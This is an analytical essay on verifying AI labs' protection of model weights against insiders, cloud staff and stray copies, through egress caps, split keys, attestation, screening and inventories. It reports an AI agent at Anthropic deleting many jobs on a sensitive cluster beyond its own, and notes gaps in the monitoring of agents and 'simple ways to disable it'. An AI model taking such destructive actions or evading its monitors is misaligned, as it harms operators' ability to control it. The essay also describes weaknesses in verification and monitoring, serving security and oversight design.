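Random selection can also address the concern that a device arrived with a hidden function. Suppose the verifier delivers 20 identical limiters, and the lab picks one at random to install and takes the other 19 apart. If the verifier had tampered with one, that limiter would have a 5% chance of being installed and a 95% chance of being taken apart. Tampering with more than one would guarantee discovery, because the lab would take at least one of them apart. Both sides should take part in the draw, for example by each throwing a die, so that neither can control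 the result.

The random draw works only if taking a device apart reveals the tampering. If all 20 devices contain the same undetectable backdoor, the draw achieves nothing. The method is therefore much more useful for splitters and simple circuits than for processors, where tampering is harder to find.

Wiring needs a different approach, such as inspecting ports at random. A hall of 1,000 servers with six network ports each has 6,000 ports to consider, including the management ports that administrators use to control servers remotely. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's prototype didn't monitor management networks. If a lab had secretly connected 60 of the ports, an inspector who checked 300 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If the lab had connected only one, the chance would be 5%.

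Random checks work well against large-scale hidden training because it needs many connections. They work less well against theft, which needs only one, so an inspector worried about theft should spend less time on the ports inside the hall and more on the cables that cross the enclave's boundary.

### Tests that would settle the question

The published attacks show that someone with a server on a workbench can fool its attestation, but not whether a lab could do so in a data centre under a verifier's cameras. A direct test would give a team ordinary technicians' access to servers like those that hold frontier models for a month, and ask them to forge an attestation report undetected. If they usually succeeded, a verifier should treat attestation as protection against outsiders and give it little weight as evidence about the lab.

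Devices on cables need to be tested in the same way. A lab's engineers, with full control of the building between inspections, could try to move a 1 TB file of random data past the verifier's limiters. The important result would be how much data got out without the verifier counting it. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's first proposed step is to repeat their experiment on more realistic hardware, followed by attempts to break it and a search for legitimate work that needs unusually high traffic.

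The lab's ability to detect a limiter built to spy on it can also be tested. A neutral laboratory could hide flaws in some of a batch of limiters, and the lab's specialists could try to find them. If they found 19 in 20 of the flaws, the random draw would give real assurance, but if they found only one in 20, the lab would have to rely on encrypting everything before it reached the device.

Amodo reports that Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a test site with racks of NVIDIA H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification equipment. The team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including the failures.

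## Which insiders and which copies escape the checks?

A verifier's equipment covers only the places where it is installed and the people who have to go through it, even if it withstands every attack. The verifier also needs to know who else can reach the weights and where any other copies are.

The table shows how the three protections affect five groups of people when the lab uses each one in its strongest form: a physical cap, a key split among several holders, and attested servers that can't get the key unless they run an approved program.

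| Who wants the weights | Egress cap | Multi-party access | Attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One employee | Works | Works | Works |
| Enough colluding employees to form a quorum | Works over the network, but not against a drive they carry out | Fails | Works until they approve a program of their own, which leaves a record |
| Administrators | Works, except during repairs to the limiter | Works | Works against commands, but not against tampering with the server |
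| Executives | Works until they order a second cable | Fails, unless an outsider holds a share of the key | Leaves a record if they order staff to approve a new program |
| Cloud and data-centre staff | Works only if the cap covers their building | Stops them requesting the key, but not reaching a server that already has it | Should work, but physical attacks can defeat it |

### One employee, or several

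An employee acting alone can't get the key or load an unapproved program, and couldn't send much out even after doing both. The remaining ways around the checks are mostly physical, such as borrowing a badge. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues therefore specifies a small lobby with two interlocking doors at every entrance to the protected zone. The doors require several forms of identification, and sensors detect a second person trying to slip through.

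Two custodians who conspire can satisfy a two-person rule, so a lab that uses the rule still relies on its judgement of the people it appoints. The SL5 draft sorts staff into five tiers. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the questionnaire for American security clearances, but the lab can check the answers only against sources that a private company may lawfully use. For the top two tiers, the lab also interviews employees and their referees. It repeats the screening every 18 months for the lowest tier and every 13 months for the highest.

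Thiergart and colleagues consider this the closest a private lab can feasibly come to a government clearance. The first of the draft's main open questions is whether that is strong enough. A lab may need government help, through classified contracts, shared intelligence or new legal powers. The draft also leaves open how to screen foreign staff to an equivalent standard, and how much monitoring is feasible in states with strict privacy laws, such as California and Illinois.

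A verifier can confirm that every custodian has a completed form and a recent interview, but not that the screening process would expose a trained spy. Screenings are also infrequent. Someone whom a foreign service recruits the day after one has up to 13 months until the next, while a cap of 1 megabit per second delays the theft of a 1 TB model by only 93 days. Continuous monitoring between screenings might notice a change in behaviour, but it is much harder for an outsider to test than a physical barrier such as a door.

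### What Linwei Ding took from Google

In the best-known insider case at an AI company, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. He had taken thousands of pages about the chips and software that Google uses to build AI supercomputers, but the case did not involve model weights. While still working at Google, he had secretly affiliated himself with two Chinese technology companies, one of which he founded.

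According to prosecutors, Ding copied text from Google's internal files into the Notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to his personal cloud account. The uploads began in May 2022. Google discovered them only at the end of 2023, after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the chief executive of a start-up. A colleague had also scanned Ding's badge at a Google office while he was in China, so the records showed him at work.

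None of the three protections would have made much difference. Ding needed the documents for his job, so a second approver would probably have let him read them. The documents weren't in a weight enclave, so an egress cap around one wouldn't have applied. Even if it had, 2 GB of files would have passed through at 1 megabit per second in under four and a half hours. Attestation covers the software on a server, and Ding used the Notes app on a laptop. One of the ten controls in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report allows only approved software to run on employees' devices, but Notes comes with every Mac.

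A block on uploads from company laptops to personal accounts is the checkable control that would have mattered. An inspector could test it by borrowing a laptop and trying to upload harmless documents in several ways, including as PDF files. The block would need to distinguish an employee's personal account from a company account with the same cloud provider, which is harder than blocking a website. It wouldn't stop someone from photographing the screen.

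The SL5 draft's rules on outside jobs and foreign contacts would have applied to Ding if he had been in the third tier or above, and its rule on reporting travel if he had been in the fourth or above. All three rules rely on employees to report honestly. The interlocking doors would have been more useful, because a colleague with a borrowed badge would still have had to pass the other identity checks.

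### Administrators and the agents they run

Administrators can bypass any protection that is only a setting, which is the main reason for a physical cap and a split key. But physical devices break and need replacing. A technician who swaps a failed rate limiter for a faster one has removed the cap, and a verifier who visits twice a year might not find out for months. A repair should require two custodians and a message to the verifier, who should assume that data can move at the link's full speed until someone has tested the new device.

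AI agents now do part of this work with their users' permissions, so a list of who can reach the weights is incomplete without the agents. One agent at Anthropic deleted many jobs on a sensitive cluster. The company believed the agent had meant to delete only its own jobs, but rud.is reports that Anthropic couldn't check this because it hadn't logged the AI use of the employee involved.

Anthropic monitors much of its internal AI traffic. According to rud.is, the monitoring covers a quarter of potentially consequential actions from the most common coding tools, but only 0.2% of other traffic in which a model uses tools. If each action has an independent 0.2% chance of selection, there is about an 18% chance that the monitor examines at least one of an agent's 100 actions. The monitoring also misses some employees and some work on sensitive clusters, and there are simple ways to disable it.

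The split key protects against agents better than the monitoring does, because an agent can't insert a smart card. But a custodian who approves whatever an agent has prepared gives that agent most of a custodian's power.

### Executives who can change the rules

An executive can get around a control by telling staff to remove it, if they comply. A chief executive could order a second cable, a new approved program or a different set of custodians, and each order might look like a normal business decision. The verifier's best protection is to hold a share of the key. Otherwise, it depends on the traces these orders leave, such as a new entry in the public log of approved programs, and on employees who are willing to report them. Governments can also put pressure on executives, and no arrangement inside the lab can prevent this.

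The SL5 draft also gives the lab's management power over building certification. Its building rules come from the American standard for rooms that hold classified intelligence, but the lab's own chief security officer or site manager certifies that a building meets them. That person usually answers to the executives whom the rules are supposed to constrain. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. A verifier from a rival state would have to do its own inspection in either case.

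### Who falls outside Anthropic's standard

Anthropic has been unusually explicit about the attackers it doesn't claim to stop. Its February risk report puts three groups outside the ASL-3 standard:

- state-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for example by recruiting an insider or developing a new kind of attack
- about ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing that can build new attacks from flaws nobody else knows about
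- sophisticated insiders, and insiders with persistent access to systems that process weights

The report defines sophistication by access instead of skill, so a research engineer who is allowed to request an afternoon's access to the weights counts as a sophisticated insider, even if they know little about hacking. The standard therefore covers only insiders who have no authorised way to reach the weights.

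The August report kept the exclusions for sophisticated insiders and advanced state attackers. According to rud.is, Anthropic added that no frontier developer currently meets the higher bar. thezvi objects that the standard has stayed the same even though Anthropic now also has to protect its unreleased internal model, whose theft he thinks would be extremely bad.

The controls can still hinder attackers that the standard excludes. For example, Anthropic makes administrators with privileged cloud access log in again every hour, which would inconvenience a state hacker with a stolen password as much as a criminal. But confirming all ten controls would be an honest basis for an audit and a poor one for a treaty, because the standard doesn't cover the people with the easiest access or the governments with the strongest motive.

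### Staff of the cloud companies

When Anthropic published its February report, customers could use Claude Opus 4.6, then its best model, directly or through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. The 2025 online essay that warned of corporate spies at these companies cited such arrangements to argue that a lab can be no more secure than its compute providers.

A server has to decrypt the weights to run the model. Technicians at the cloud company have physical access to that server, and an executive who supported a theft could keep other staff from interfering. Given enough time alone with a machine, a skilled team can usually read its memory. Anthropic had promised to protect its weights from corporate espionage teams, and a cloud company that builds its own AI models would gain more from them than almost anyone. The essay considered a theft unlikely. It put the chance that at least one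 of the three companies had a capable team at about 50%, and the chance that any would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year at about 6%.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applies its ASL-3 protections to every environment where it deploys models, with no exceptions for cloud environments. He couldn't discuss particular partnerships. He later said that a policy change in May 2025, which excluded sophisticated insiders from the standard, addressed the concern.

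The two answers are compatible, since a lab can use the same controls everywhere and still exclude people who could get around them. But anyone who gives the second answer concedes much of the argument if "insiders" includes the staff of other companies. The essay's author had understood the exclusion to cover 50 to 100 people, and estimated that the broader reading would cover 2,000 to 3,000. Another Anthropic employee doubted that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorised access to the weights. The author answered that authorisation didn't matter, because a thief only needs to be able to reach the machine.

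For a verifier, the number of people who can reach the machine matters more than the number who have permission. If each person had a 0.1% chance per year of becoming a thief, the chance of at least one thief in a given year would be about 7% among 75 people and 92% among 2,500.

The cloud companies have a stronger defence than the dispute over definitions suggests. Amazon designed its Nitro servers so that no employee, however senior, can log in and read a customer's data. NCC Group, a security company that reviewed the design, found no gaps that would undermine this claim. The review is good evidence about administrators and technicians using ordinary tools, but weaker evidence about a team with an executive's support that attaches its own equipment to the server, as researchers did in the memory attacks published since 2025.

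Some people at smaller suppliers also have access to models. According to rud.is, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic used a flaw in a data-collection platform in April 2026 to get a key to Anthropic's models, which gave them access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic shut them out within 90 minutes of finding out. The key let them use the models but not copy the weights, so the incident is stronger evidence that suppliers need checking than that they would steal weights.

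Clinton may well be right about Anthropic's protections, but an outsider can't confirm that from a statement that leaves out the partners. A lab could write the verifier's right to inspect into its contracts with cloud companies. Otherwise, a verifier might measure every cable at the lab's own site while most copies were in buildings it couldn't enter.

### Where the copies are

Serving one model through four channels requires several copies, and each cloud company may run the model in many data centres. Anthropic also offers Claude Gov, a version for national security work, in Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds. Its users need at least a Secret clearance, and Anthropic said in February that it didn't monitor what they did. An American auditor with the right clearance might be able to inspect those copies, but a Chinese inspector couldn't.

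Training produces many copies of a model besides the one that is released. A lab regularly saves the state of a training run so that a hardware failure doesn't destroy weeks of work. A run that lasts 100 days and saves a checkpoint every six hours produces 400 of them. The early checkpoints are of little use, but those from the last few days may be almost as good as the finished model. The lab may keep some as backups, while researchers make copies to compress, fine-tune or study. These copies often have different file names and hashes from the released model, so a search for the official file wouldn't find them.

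Anthropic's February report inventories the company's models by category, such as major commercial models, legacy models and models for internal research, and notes where each category runs. This is useful for judging risk, but the inventory doesn't count copies. The SL5 draft requires an inventory of a lab's suppliers but not of copies of the weights, perhaps because this first version concentrates on measures that take years to prepare.

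### Limiting undeclared copies

Searching for stray copies is nearly hopeless, because a 1 TB model fits on one drive and a large lab may have thousands of drives full of encrypted data that looks random. It is easier to make most copies useless. If the training servers encrypt every checkpoint before it leaves their protected memory, anyone who copies the file can't use it without the key. The verifier can then track a few keys instead of an unknown number of files.

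The lab should use a different encryption key for each site and each purpose. When researchers finish with a set of copies, the hardware security module that holds the key can delete it in front of the verifier. Every copy encrypted with that key then becomes unreadable, including any that people have forgotten. This works only if the key has never left protected hardware.

The verifier can notice misuse by counting key releases. Suppose the module released keys 1,040 times in a month, and maintenance records account for 1,000 of those as server restarts. The other 40 may have followed crashes that nobody recorded, but one of them may be a theft. The verifier can't tell from the total, so each log entry should identify the machine that received the key. The verifier can then check whether that machine is on the declared list and restarted at that time. A forged attestation report could still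 make a theft look like a restart, so this check depends on the security of the hardware that produces the reports.

An inventory would connect the keys to physical places by listing each copy's site, key, planned deletion date and the person responsible for it. It should include copies in transit, such as encrypted drives that couriers carry between enclaves. Inspectors can test whether the listed copies exist by picking entries at random and asking to see the copies, but this doesn't test whether the list is complete.

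Another of Anthropic's ten controls is a set of rules in its cloud systems that prevent anyone from writing weights to storage outside the security perimeter. A verifier could test these rules by trying to save a dummy model to an outside location from several kinds of account, including an administrator's. The rules don't cover drives that somebody plugs into a machine.

### Copies older than the controls

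Suppose an engineer copied the unencrypted weights to a personal drive in March, and the lab installed all three protections in June. The engineer could use that copy without sending it through the capped exit, requesting a key or running it on an attested server, so every check would pass and its results would be accurate. Encrypting the lab's weights again with a new key wouldn't protect the copy, because it was never encrypted.

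Time does more than inspection to reduce this risk. RAND, in its report on algorithmic insights, cites an estimate that the computing power needed to train a language model to a fixed standard halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If the trend continues and the price of computing stays the same, a stolen model that cost *V*₀ to train saves the thief, after *t* months, only

$$V(t) = V_0 \times 2^{-t/8}$$

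A copy of a $200 million model would be worth about $71 million after one year and $25 million after two. These figures measure only what the thief saves on training. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon remains just as dangerous when it is cheap to reproduce, although by then others may have built models with the same ability.

When a lab trains a model from scratch, the weights begin as random numbers, which are useless to a thief, so controls in place on the first day cover the model's whole history. The verifier can attend that first day, much as it would attend the creation of a key. But labs often build a new model by training an old one further, and if the old weights leaked, the thief already has much of the new model. The verifier should therefore ask what the training run started from, and an attested training program could sign a record of it.

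### Secrets short enough to say aloud

Ding's documents belong to a large class of secrets that none of these measures cover. In a July 2026 report, RAND identified 44 ways to steal this kind of know-how, which it calls algorithmic insights, in nine categories. A brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to steal an insight.

A 100-word description of a new training method takes up about 600 bytes. It could be sent out in five thousandths of a second under a cap of 1 megabit per second, and an employee could remember it. RAND found that valuable ideas aren't reliably harder to steal than trivial ones, so they have no natural "size defense". Its example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Experts at RAND's workshop said someone could have given away an idea like that in an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

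RAND consulted 20 specialists, who rated the routes through people as highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. Many leaks can come from loyal employees who say too much in a conference talk or to a friend at another lab. Rivals can also infer some techniques from how a product behaves.

For a well-resourced rival state, the right training insight could be worth more than any one set of weights. Someone who steals weights can use the model immediately, while someone who steals a training method still needs chips, data and engineers but can apply the method to every model they build afterwards. RAND gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who had stolen this technique before it was published could have improved every language model they went on to train.

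RAND's main remedy is compartmentalisation, or dividing the work so that few people know a whole technique. A verifier could check part of this by comparing the list of people who can open a code repository with the list of people who need it. The stricter levels would require isolated buildings and limits on researchers' travel and communication, possibly with government support. The SL5 draft already calls for soundproof walls and bans microphones in protected areas, but these measures can't stop researchers from sharing what they know outside work or after changing jobs.

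RAND suggests that a lab could reasonably protect its weights more strongly than its insights. A verifier can accept that too, provided an agreement doesn't treat secure weights as proof that a rival can't catch up.

### Evidence that the coverage is complete enough

Tests in which people play the five insider roles would give the most useful evidence about people. One tester would have an engineer's account, two would act as corrupt custodians, one would have administrator rights, one would carry a genuine written order from an executive, and one would work as a technician at the cloud company. Each would try to remove a dummy file the size of the model. The verifier would record which control stopped them and whether it learned of the attempt from its own equipment or from the lab.

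A few failed attempts wouldn't be enough. If *n* independent attempts all fail, the highest success rate that is still plausible at the usual 95% confidence level is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If testers fail twenty times in a row, their true success rate could still be as high as 14%. Lowering that limit below 5% takes 59 straight failures. The result also applies only to attackers about as skilled as the testers, so a lab that wants to claim protection from states would need testers about as skilled as state attackers.

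The lab should also be able to say how many people, including those at its suppliers, could reach the weights without anyone else's help. The verifier can compare that figure with door records, cloud access logs and staff lists. If the lab can't give a figure for a cloud company, it is unknown how well the lab's protections cover that company's staff, even if the lab's own building is secure.

Biologists have a method for estimating how many fish are in a lake without catching them all, and it could help with copies. Two teams search the lab's systems independently. If the first finds *A* copies, the second finds *B*, and *M* of these are the same, the estimated total is

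$$N \approx \frac{A \times B}{M}$$

Suppose one team finds 40 copies and the other finds 50, with 38 in common. Together they have found 52 different copies, and the formula estimates about 53 in total, so they have probably missed only one. If only 25 were in common, they would have found 65 of an estimated 80 copies and missed 15.

The method works for copies people have forgotten, such as an old backup or a researcher's abandoned experiment. It underestimates the number of deliberately hidden copies, because both teams are likely to miss the same ones. The lab could measure this weakness by asking a third team to hide 20 dummy models as well as it can and counting how many the searchers find. Even if they found all 20, the result would apply only to the systems they searched. The verifier would have to rely on a witness to report a drive kept in somebody's house, so the agreement should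 include protection for whistleblowers alongside the cables and keys.
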